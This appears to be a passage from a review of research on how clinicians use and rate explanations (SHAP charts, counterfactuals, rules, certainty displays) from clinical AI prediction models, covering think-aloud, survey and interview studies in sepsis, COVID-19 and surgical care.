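- the recommendation and a bar chart of five possible treatments, with the system's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it

The researchers deliberately picked patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what past clinicians had most often done. This was a good way to observe disagreement, but the agreement rates therefore don't show how often clinicians would accept the AI's advice on ordinary patients.

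On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the recommendation in words, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the confidence they reported in the treatment they had just chosen didn't differ significantly between displays. The SHAP chart always came after the recommendation in words, so some of the improvement in ratings could come from getting used to the system.

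The clinicians' decisions changed less than their opinions. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each of the three displays that included advice, and 33% of the time without advice. Each display covered 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. Adding the SHAP chart to the recommendation did not increase agreement with the AI.

The advice may still have had an effect that this measure doesn't capture. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the attending physicians chose for that patient, compared with 50% with AI. Of the 36 decisions made with AI that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. Some clinicians apparently moved away from the usual treatment without adopting the recommended one, although these differences weren't statistically significant either.

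### Four ways of using the advice

The recordings suggest why the overall rate barely moved. The researchers coded what each clinician said about each decision and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment every time | One refused to start a vasopressor because the patient's high blood sugar was probably causing heavy fluid loss in the urine |
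| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of the advice and changed or postponed others | One accepted that a patient might need a vasopressor but gave fluid first, planning to add the drug within a couple of hours if there was no response |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were | One followed it for a borderline patient and dismissed a vasopressor dose for another |
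| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | One chose the treatment with the highest score because the data looked good |

Seniority doesn't explain who fell into which group. Both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. The negotiators rated the advice much more useful than the others did (4.6 vs. 2.8 out of 7), even though it influenced only half of their decisions.

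Most experiments on clinical AI record whether a clinician accepted or rejected a recommendation, which would misdescribe half of this group. A doctor who gives the fluid now and holds back the vasopressor has used the advice, but is recorded as rejecting it if only full agreement counts as acceptance. The SHAP chart helped negotiators decide how seriously to take the recommendation as a whole, but not which parts to follow, because it gave no separate reasons for the fluid and the vasopressor. The bar chart of alternative treatments did help with that choice. One physician wanted to restart vasopressors, saw that very few past clinicians had done so for similar patients, and gave fluid instead.

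In 45 of the 72 decisions with AI, the researchers found no sign that the advice had influenced the clinician. Clinicians can report only the influences they notice, so this count may miss some. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) used the think-aloud method with ten oncologists judging predictions of lung cancer relapse. They caution that the method captures only what a person is actively holding in mind, and that people under heavy mental load may stop talking. The researchers in the eye-tracking study say that having to talk may also change how people approach the task, but Anjara and colleagues cite evidence that, with careful instructions, it only slows them slightly.

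Sivaraman and colleagues later tested negotiation on a larger scale, with 228 critical-care physicians and six difficult sepsis vignettes. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose of fluid or vasopressor. These choices were optimal far more often than choices further away.

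These physicians improved on weak advice without seeing which variables had influenced it, so a doctor can apparently correct a recommendation by comparing it with the patient. But the advice also led to errors. Physicians chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% without AI, and this increase was no smaller for poor advice than for good. Their 56.3% was also not significantly better than the 47.1% for physicians without AI. The experiment had no group that saw explanations, so it can't show whether a SHAP chart would have helped or hindered this kind of correction.

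### An unexpected variable

In the think-aloud study, a physician with more than ten years in intensive care assumed that a recommendation was based on central venous pressure. Doctors often use this pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient needs. The SHAP chart pointed to a change in blood urea nitrogen instead. The physician said that this "makes you try and guess where the recommendations are coming from" and that it took extra mental energy.

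Part of the problem was that, as in the London vignette experiment, the explanations showed only why a patient belonged in a particular group, not why the AI Clinician recommended a treatment for that group. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a patient belonged to a given group, and calculated SHAP values for that model. But the physician wanted a reason to give a particular drug, as did the participant who asked why a low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids. The researchers acknowledge that explaining only the grouping limited how useful the charts could be.

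The chart also left out central venous pressure. It showed only five variables, so a clinician couldn't tell whether the model lacked the pressure or had used it and ranked it below the top five. The difference matters to a clinician who thinks the pressure should decide the treatment. They can adjust for it if the model lacked it, but if the model had already used it, adjusting would count it twice.

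Clinicians rated cases as harder when they had more AI information. Compared with the display without AI, ratings rose by 1.08 points on a 7-point scale with the chart of alternative treatments and by 0.79 points with the SHAP chart, though the SHAP increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The display without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the increase. The added difficulty also isn't clearly bad, because some negotiators spent the extra effort on options they had overlooked. Clinicians who ignored the AI mostly wasted that effort, and several became less sure of a decision they didn't change.

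Recommendations that conflicted with ordinary practice also affected clinicians' trust, whatever the explanation showed. Eight of the 24 clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which call for fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. One physician began to lose faith in it when it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate. Others objected to fluid doses as small as 75 ml over four hours, which they would never order. A list of influential variables could not have addressed that objection, because the small doses resulted from how the developers had divided doses into bands.

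### Typical and unusual values

Which variables are displayed may matter more than how their importance is calculated. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians in intensive-care training to think aloud over four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with AI information. One display compared the patient with the 100 most similar past patients. It listed the features on which the patient most closely matched them, much like the list in the London vignette experiment, and the features that set the patient apart.

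The unusual features influenced physicians, but the researchers saw no sign that the shared ones did. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. According to the case notes, a recent heart scan had shown no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble, then concluded that the old problem had resolved and the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who saw the same case without AI was willing to give more than a litre.

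The flag led to the opposite of what it seemed to suggest because the physicians treated it as something to check. It reminded them of a question about the patient, and they could look up the answer in the notes. A shared feature gives a doctor nothing to check, since it shows only that the patient is typical. The finding comes from five people and one patient, and nobody knows whether the extra fluid would have been the better treatment. It does suggest an easy change for developers who already compare patients in this way: show a patient's unusual features before the typical ones.

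In the same study, merely mentioning a treatment led more physicians to consider it, whatever reasons came with it. For another patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six who saw no AI considered them.

### Who checks the reasons

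Screen recordings can also show whether clinicians examine an explanation. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 kidney and obstetrics clinicians in China. AICare draws a curve of the patient's risk over successive visits, lists the variables that matter most to the latest prediction, and adds a summary written by a language model. The importance scores come from weights inside the neural network, so they aren't SHAP values, but they look much the same on the screen. Each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five without it.

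Usable recordings existed for 12 clinicians, nine senior (more than five years' experience) and three junior. On average, the seniors more often inspected points on the risk curve (2.1 times vs. 0.6) and paged through the list of variables (2.0 vs. 0.9). Zhu and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians were testing the system's logic, while juniors used the system to organise their own thinking. But the recordings can't show why someone moved a cursor. Several participants called the risk chart messy or overwhelming, so the seniors may have kept going back to it because they found it confusing.

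The interviews are better evidence that clinicians compared the reasons with what they knew. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a situation where the physician thought this made no sense. A nurse suspected that it overrated uric acid. But an attending physician who normally watched albumin and potassium noticed that the system emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, and said that this "opened up my thinking" and was a reason to consult the literature.

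Clinicians' confidence rose significantly with AICare, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, but their accuracy didn't change reliably. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy only among the eight clinicians at one hospital. The five seniors were correct 56% of the time without the system and 80% with it, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' drop amounts to two cases out of 15, so this is at most weak evidence that checking the reasons protects people from a system's mistakes.

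## What clinicians say in ratings and surveys

Much of the research on explanations in health care relies on questionnaires. Recording how doctors make decisions is much more expensive because it takes equipment and hours of analysis for each participant. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, evaluated explanations from a working AI system. Researchers measured understanding in 33 of the studies and trust in about 30, but compared users' answers with the correct ones in only 23. Of the 82 studies, 35 used tabular data, the kind that most health-record models use, and only five of those 35 checked users' answers.

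These counts probably understate how often researchers study decisions, because the review excluded studies in which people made up the AI's predictions or explanations. This excluded experiments like the antidepressant study, and researchers who want to test wrong advice often write it themselves. But even the measures of understanding were mostly weak. In 17 of the 33 studies, the only evidence that users understood was that they said so. The samples were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods.

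*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of decision-support systems. Twelve had fewer than 30 participants, and most took place in simulated settings. Clinicians' opinions were mostly positive but did not always change their decisions. In one study, seven clinicians tried a system that predicts ventricular fibrillation, a deadly heart rhythm. They found the display of key variables useful, but it didn't change what they did.

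### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three kinds of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. Unlike many such studies, theirs used a real model and computed the explanations from it. The model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, using 55 variables recorded over time. For one patient, the three explanations were as follows:

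- The attribution, computed with Integrated Gradients, gave a score to each variable at each time point. The patient's oxygen supply 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average of the other values.
- The counterfactual showed that a lower heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply, together with a higher blood pressure, would take the patient out of the top 5% of risk.
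- The rule listed four conditions, including lactate above 1.4 and a heart rate above 92. As long as all four held, changes in the other variables were unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5%.

Each clinician worked through five cases. For each case, they read a table of the patient's values, then chose and ranked the five variables that best showed the patient was at high risk. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each explanation, they could revise their ranking, and they rated several statements from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly).

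| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Clinicians rated attributions highest on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. Attributions scored 0.54 for trust, about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", and led the other two kinds of explanation by about a fifth of a point. When clinicians rated each kind of explanation in general at the end of the survey, attributions still led, but the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

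The changes to the ranking come closest to measuring behaviour in this study, but the task favoured attributions. Clinicians had to rank five variables, and the attribution chart showed at least five, with a score for each. The counterfactuals changed 3.8 variables on average and didn't show which mattered most. The patient table also contained only 13 of the model's 55 variables, and each of these appeared in at least one of the explanations. Clinicians therefore started with a narrower set of variables taken from the explanations, which may have reduced the number of changes they made.

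A changed ranking is also hard to interpret. A doctor who moves oxygen supply to the top after seeing the chart may have noticed a deterioration they had overlooked, or may have copied the model. Brown and colleagues had no agreed correct ranking, so they couldn't tell whether the new rankings were better than the old ones. They still compare the explanations to a second opinion and suggest that the explanations can improve decisions.

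The study also can't show whether explanations help clinicians judge a prediction, because the model was right in every case. Brown and colleagues took five patients from the top 5% of predicted risk and altered some of their values to raise the risk further. A clinician on the team then confirmed that the cases looked high-risk. More trust was therefore always appropriate, so a chart that raised trust in any prediction, right or wrong, would also have done well.

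### Nurses, physicians and the length of the list

Before and after the cases, the clinicians rated how important it is for a model to explain its predictions. Physicians' ratings rose significantly, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that reasons are more useful to physicians, who diagnose patients and plan their treatment, than to nurses, who more often follow protocols that a list of reasons wouldn't alter. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Nurses and physicians did not differ significantly in how much the explanations increased their trust or changed their rankings.

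Most clinicians wanted short explanations. Thirty of the 39 (77%) preferred to see only the top few variables and their scores, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule. But a short list can leave clinicians unsure about the variables it omits, as with the physician who couldn't tell whether the sepsis model had ignored central venous pressure or ranked it sixth. The clinicians in this survey made no decisions that depended on a missing variable, so they had little reason to notice this problem.

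Brown and colleagues also recommend that hospitals offer several kinds of explanation together. Only 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted this, and seven of those wanted all three kinds. Adding explanations would also conflict with most of the group's preference for brevity. The clinicians who finished the survey may have been unusually interested in explanations, since 23 of the 62 who started did not complete it and those who did took 48 minutes on average.

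### Heatmaps, charts and sentences

In one survey, 206 clinicians recruited through the online platform Prolific compared three displays of the same SHAP values. The values came from a model that uses ten variables recorded over seven hours to predict which intensive-care patients will soon need intubation (a breathing tube connected to a ventilator). The displays were a heatmap (a grid of coloured cells), a bar chart over time, and a force plot over time, in which bars show what raises or lowers the score.

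According to *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade-press summary of the survey, clinicians rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, although they found it less clear at first. The researchers think it rated highest because it fits how clinicians already reason about these patients. Intensive-care charts usually have one row for each measurement and one column for each hour, so the heatmap's layout is familiar. The heatmap also shows when a variable began to affect the prediction, whereas a single bar for breathing rate looks the same whether the patient has been breathing faster for six hours or only for the last one.

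The result suggests that quick ratings can mislead, because the heatmap would not have come first if the researchers had asked only which display was clearest at first sight. But all three displays used SHAP, so the survey compares ways of presenting attributions and doesn't show whether clinicians need them.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, varied both the method and the format of explanations. They used QCancer, which estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors to help British general practitioners decide whom to refer. They describe earlier work in which a simple chart of the variables' weights did not make these doctors trust or use the tool more, possibly because they had trouble understanding the chart. The new study therefore tested a simpler alternative to SHAP called Occlusion-1.

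Occlusion-1 replaces one of the patient's values with that of a healthy reference patient and measures how far the prediction moves. In the running sepsis example, it gives lactate 0.25 (the fall from 0.40 to 0.15) and respiratory rate 0.20 (the fall from 0.40 to 0.20). These numbers are easier to explain than SHAP values, but they add up to 0.45, although the two variables together raised the risk by only 0.30. The mismatch can be much larger, as in a vignette about a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk of cancer was 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gave difficulty swallowing 30.8 percentage points, age 28.7, indigestion 22.1 and smoking 17.7. These four add up to 99 points, because removing any one of them would remove most of the risk.

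The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, rated their understanding of the explanations from 0 to 10. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

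Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than method. The public's ratings support this. The two charts scored about the same, and the text scored about one point higher than the chart with the same content. The students, if anything, seem to have responded to the method. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text almost equally, and both about half a point above the SHAP chart, although only the text's advantage was statistically significant. On trust, the students rated the Occlusion-1 chart significantly above the SHAP chart but not the text.

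The study did not include a text version of the SHAP explanation, because Rago and colleagues doubted that they could put SHAP values into words that were both accurate and easy to follow. It is therefore unknown whether text would have helped SHAP too. The sentences in the study were much plainer than a clinical explanation and only restated the numbers, for example that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.793%. In the blood experiment, clinicians accepted more of the advice when they saw a clinical explanation along with the SHAP chart.

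Clinical experts also preferred graphics combined with text in *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a system that makes predictions from clinical text. The usual SHAP chart for text gives each word its own bar. The experts rated versions that grouped the values by symptom higher, and those that added a short narrative summary highest. Of their 20 written comments, six favoured graphs with text and four asked for concise formats such as bullet points. Grouping by symptom probably helped because doctors think about symptoms, such as hallucinations or poor sleep, rather than single words.

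### Reading the chart without knowing what it measures

Rago and colleagues also tested participants' understanding. After each explanation, participants picked the most important variable. Among the medical students, 86% got this right for at least three of their four vignettes. Participants then had to choose the correct description of the explanation's percentages from four options. For SHAP, the students were right about 24% of the time (odds of 0.32), compared with 25% expected from guessing. They did better with Occlusion-1, at about 39%.

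The students could therefore find the longest bar but didn't know what its length meant, even though they had rated their understanding of the SHAP chart at 6.18 out of 10 and the screen had included a short description of the values. One of the wrong options may have made the test too hard, because it described a variable's percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with that variable, which is a reasonable informal summary of SHAP. It would be a more serious mistake to read the percentage as the change in risk if the variable returned to normal, because that misreading leads doctors to correct an abnormal value in the belief that this will lower the patient's risk.

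Experienced clinicians may not understand SHAP explanations any better. One of the cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Clinicians in Brown and colleagues' survey gave their highest rating, 0.88, to their own understanding of the attribution, but no question tested that understanding.

### Agreement with wrong predictions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* surveyed ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each assessed ten real COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. For each patient, the doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which is a model that displays the links between its variables and so doesn't need a separate explanation. They gave ratings and said whether they agreed with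 each prediction.

SHAP was the favourite in 58% of the judgements. The infectious-disease doctors chose it 72% of the time. The emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%, and one of them compared the tree to the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. Two doctors thought aloud during the survey, and both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. The network did worst, and one of the doctors who thought aloud, a specialist with at least ten years' experience, said that using it would require taking a course.

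These preferences varied a great deal between doctors. Two doctors, one from each department, rated the explanations for each patient. No pair's agreement was above 0.35 for any of the three explanations, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital that chose a display by asking a few of its doctors might get a different answer by asking a few others.

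The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Orłowska, in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, confirms the figure and reports which predictions the doctors rejected. The rest of the breakdown follows from those counts:

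| Prediction | Judgements | Doctor agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| Wrong, hospital for a patient who had gone home | 24 | 21 (88%) |
| Wrong, home for a patient who had been admitted | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The doctors accepted 39 of the 50 wrong predictions (78%). They were more willing to overrule the model when following it would have sent an ill patient home, which is the more dangerous mistake.

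This apparently severe over-reliance may be overstated, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Doctors might reasonably have decided otherwise, and the think-aloud sessions suggest that many of these patients were borderline. The doctors in the survey also had much less information than the ones who had treated the patients. One of them, looking at the data of a 92-year-old with pneumonia, said it was essential to see the patient in person.

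The design also encouraged agreement. Each doctor saw five correct predictions before any wrong ones, because the researchers didn't want early mistakes to prejudice the doctors against the explanations. Orłowska reports that the survey took between 6 and 85 minutes, so the fastest doctor had about 36 seconds per patient to read the data, look at three explanations and answer eight questions. The doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so the experiment can't separate the explanations' effects. It also had no condition in which doctors saw the recommendation alone.

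Orłowska suggests that a chart that is easy to understand may be too convincing. The doctors rated SHAP as significantly easier to understand than the tree only for patients whom the model had wrongly assigned to hospital, and they caught three of those 24 errors. In the eight cases where they correctly refused to send a patient home, they rated the tree more helpful than SHAP, perhaps because it had made them think harder. The hypothesis is good, but the evidence for it is very thin because it consists of a handful of judgements by doctors who had seen both explanations.

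### What a high rating can mean

Clinicians may give an explanation a high rating because it matches what they expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, ten participants said that the SHAP explanations fitted their clinical experience, and one said that the top variable was "what I would have guessed at first glance". This match is reassuring when the prediction is right, but the chart for the patient who has just had a seizure also lists what a doctor expects to see in sepsis, so it would probably get a high rating too.

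In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists rated explanations of a heart-disease model from 1 to 5. They gave the highest rating, 4.5, to a SHAP plot of the variables that matter most across all patients. This plot is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide whether one patient's risk score is right. Counterfactual statements came next with 4.2, and one clinician praised them as useful for advising patients. One such statement was that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the risk by 15%. But the 15% is how much the model's risk score would change, and a doctor who repeated it to a patient would be presenting it as the effect of treatment.

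Ratings are more reliable for finding displays that won't work. The doctors in Pavia found the Bayesian network hard to read, and few doctors will use a display they can't read during a busy shift. Ratings can also show that a layout suits one department better than another, or that clinicians want fewer variables, before anyone spends money building the display into the hospital's software. A small sample may be enough for these purposes. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60, and the researchers said this was not evidence of clinical benefit.

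Trust ratings could say something about judgement if researchers collected them separately for correct and wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians rate their trust from 1 to 5 with two different charts, and the model is right nine times out of ten:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart A | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.49 |
| Chart B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.85 |

Most surveys would report only the last column, which favors chart A. Chart B is safer because trust in it falls when the model is wrong. In their antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues did separate ratings of correct and wrong recommendations, and clinicians rated the wrong ones almost as helpful as the correct ones.

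Even then, researchers would have to check the ratings against decisions, because doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to what they did in both the sepsis-dose and the eye-tracking experiments. This check takes more participants than many hospitals can supply. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians to study them in depth instead of using statistics, because thorough interviews are more informative than average scores from a handful of people.

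## What clinicians asked for in interviews and design studies

In interviews, clinicians can ask for something that nobody has built, whereas surveys show which of the researchers' displays they prefer. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten physicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care physicians to imagine an unexpected alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the emergency physicians to imagine an unexpected high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

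The physicians asked which variables had driven the prediction, how the patient's condition had changed, how certain the model was, what information it lacked, and what they should do next. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues heard similar requests in Australia when they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and they counted how many clinicians made each request.

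| Request | Clinicians who raised it (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs, not isolated routine values | 10 |
| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Short explanations that clinicians can choose to open | 7 |
| The model's certainty and possible bias | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text | 5 |
| Likely causes of the deterioration, such as sepsis | 3 |

### What small interview studies can establish

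Ten interviews are enough to discover a common request. If one in three clinicians wants something and would say so, there is a 98% chance that at least one of ten will mention it. The chance falls to 40% for a request that only one in twenty would make. Such a small sample is much worse for measuring how common a request is. Four of the ten Toronto physicians mentioned wanting to know the variables behind the model's decision, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

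The participants in these studies weren't a random sample. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose physicians who already knew about machine-learning tools, and the other teams mostly recruited through colleagues or at their own hospitals. People who volunteer to talk about AI may want more explanation than those who don't.

The Toronto interview guide included direct questions about whether the top measurements, the model's confidence and examples of similar patients would help, and it is easy to say yes to more information when there is no downside. But the physicians saw little use for similar patients in intensive care or emergency work, where there is no time to read about them, and they pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. Because they rejected one option, their other answers are more credible.

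### Factors that clinicians can check

The Toronto physicians asked to see which variables mattered for an individual patient and which mattered across all patients, and SHAP charts supply both. They wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own when they disagreed with it. They also wanted reasons that would help them justify decisions to patients and colleagues. This is a different purpose from catching errors, because a chart of sensible-looking factors helps a doctor defend a wrong decision as well as a right one.

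Clinicians were selective about which factors they wanted shown. One argument was that age is not worth showing, even if it affects the prediction, when the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age. An Australian nurse similarly said that listing a long stay adds nothing because everyone knows it raises the risk of complications. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 German cardiovascular professionals (12 cardiologists, two nurses and an internist) compared a SHAP chart with two other kinds of explanation, and 12 ranked SHAP first. Ten of them criticised one of the alternatives, a rule with two variables, as too simple or obvious, including one who said, "I already knew that."

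Clinicians want factors that agree with medical knowledge and also tell them something new. These two wishes can conflict, and Nagendran and colleagues noticed the same tension among the sepsis doctors they studied.

Clinicians may ask for the factors and still not use them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic, a widely used American health-record system. Four of the six complained that they couldn't interpret its score. The module already showed each factor's percentage contribution, but only one of the six knew this, because the percentages were deep in the interface. One physician looked only at the colour of the score and then followed the routine they had used for years.

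### When two explanations conflict

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians respond when two methods explain the same prediction differently, which is a common problem with attributions. They used a real model that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger a hospital's early-warning score. The 14 clinicians saw two patients whose deterioration the model had predicted correctly, with two lists of three factors for each patient. For one patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that later triggered the score, and the other list left that sign out. For the other patient, both lists included the sign that triggered the score but ranked it differently.

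Most of the 14 clinicians resolved the conflict between explanations by going back to the patient. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it with everything else they knew. Three said different reasons can lead to the same decision, as often happens in medicine. One senior doctor said the disagreement was not an issue. Another preferred one of the methods because "it fits with my ground truth". Three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

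Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate conflicting explanations as long as the prediction is accurate, but a clinician on a ward doesn't yet know whether it is. If the model is wrong, choosing the explanation that fits their own view could make a false alarm look convincing. Both predictions in the interviews were correct, so we can't tell from this study how often that would happen. Going to see the patient is a good response either way, but it makes little use of the explanation, since a bare alert would prompt the same visit.

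### Trends and normal values

Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians asked for trends. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports the same request from clinicians in Bristol. The researchers interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from one intensive care unit about two fictional patients, without showing them any tool. One doctor, discussing when patients are ready to leave intensive care, said "it's all about the trend". A German cardiologist said that a predicted risk of 83% meant little, but that a tenfold rise in risk would be a reason to call the patient at once.

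The German prototype couldn't show such a rise, because the researchers had trained its model on single laboratory results from 118 patients. Other teams have built displays of change over time, including the SHAP heatmap for intubation risk and the risk curve in AICare, but neither study showed that displaying trends improved decisions.

SHAP could answer the cardiologist's request more directly by comparing the patient with their own data from yesterday instead of with the average patient. The SHAP values would then add up to the change in the patient's score since yesterday. If the score rose from 0.10 to 0.40, the chart would divide the 0.30 rise among the variables that had changed. None of these interview studies tried such a chart.

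A German heart-failure nurse wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges. These are easy to add and would help with the confusion, described earlier, over bar colours that depend on the comparison group's average. But the normal range for people in general may be wrong for a particular patient. A Bristol nurse pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. Suppose a patient whose systolic pressure is usually 160 arrives with 120, which is also the average in the model's data. In a linear model, the SHAP value for blood pressure is zero, even though the pressure has fallen by 40. If the model has no record of the patient's usual pressure, its risk score doesn't reflect the fall either, and changing the chart can't fix that.

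### How certain the model is

The Toronto physicians wanted a measure of certainty with each prediction, because a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one patient. An Australian doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps as confidence intervals.

A risk score doesn't show how much it could change as more results arrive. Two patients can both have a score of 0.40, one after a full set of blood tests and the other on arrival, when the missing results could still move the score to 0.10 or 0.80. The two scores call for different responses, but a SHAP chart explains both in the same way.

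Some of the Toronto physicians suggested that the system should report a result only when it is very certain, to reduce alarm fatigue (the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones). But the emergency physicians in the study of the Epic module wanted help at the first encounter with a patient, when the record holds few results and the model is least certain. Hiding uncertain predictions would therefore hide many of the ones they asked for.

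A measure of certainty can also mislead. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy or missing data from uncertainty about the model itself. Even with complete data, a model can give a wrong prediction with high confidence for a kind of patient that was rare in its training data. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people trust an AI system more when it displays higher confidence, which helps them only if the confidence is justified.

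### What the model doesn't know

The Toronto physicians would accept a model that performed poorly in some situations if they knew which ones and why, for instance because it had no access to part of a patient's history.

*Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 sessions with 16 surgeons and four anaesthetists at an academic hospital in the southeastern United States. The participants discussed a surgical case and then a prototype of MySurgeryRisk, which predicts nine surgical complications from the health record. One surgeon asked what the system would do with a cholesterol result more than a year old. Others said that medication lists and diagnoses in the record are often out of date, so they have to ask the patient again.

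Some of the facts clinicians rely on most are rarely in the record. An anaesthetist said that a patient who runs ten miles a day is a completely different case from one who has trouble getting out of bed, even if both look very ill at the moment. The Bristol clinicians made the same point about what they learn by looking at the patient from the end of the bed.

One group also noticed that the training data covered only patients who had surgery. The model therefore can't show what happens to similar patients who don't have an operation, and a surgeon needs that comparison when deciding whether to operate.

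A SHAP chart rarely shows which inputs are missing or outdated, and it can hide a missing one. If the software fills in a missing lactate with the average value, a linear model gives lactate a SHAP value of zero, as it would for a patient whose measured lactate was average. A list of missing and outdated inputs beside the score would let the clinician distinguish a missing result from an average one. The MySurgeryRisk prototype included model cards, which are fact sheets about how developers built and tested a model, but these describe the whole model and can't show which results are missing for one patient. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the system should be open about how it handles inconsistent data, but they hadn't yet tested a way to do this.

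### Evidence that the model works

Some clinicians were willing to do without an explanation if they had good evidence. In nearly all the surgical sessions, participants mentioned a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which predicts complications from 20 characteristics that the user types in. One surgeon recalled reading the published studies, finding that they fitted, and thinking, "Okay, fine, I'll use this black box." Nine of the 14 Australians likewise said that evidence and clinical usefulness affected their trust, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

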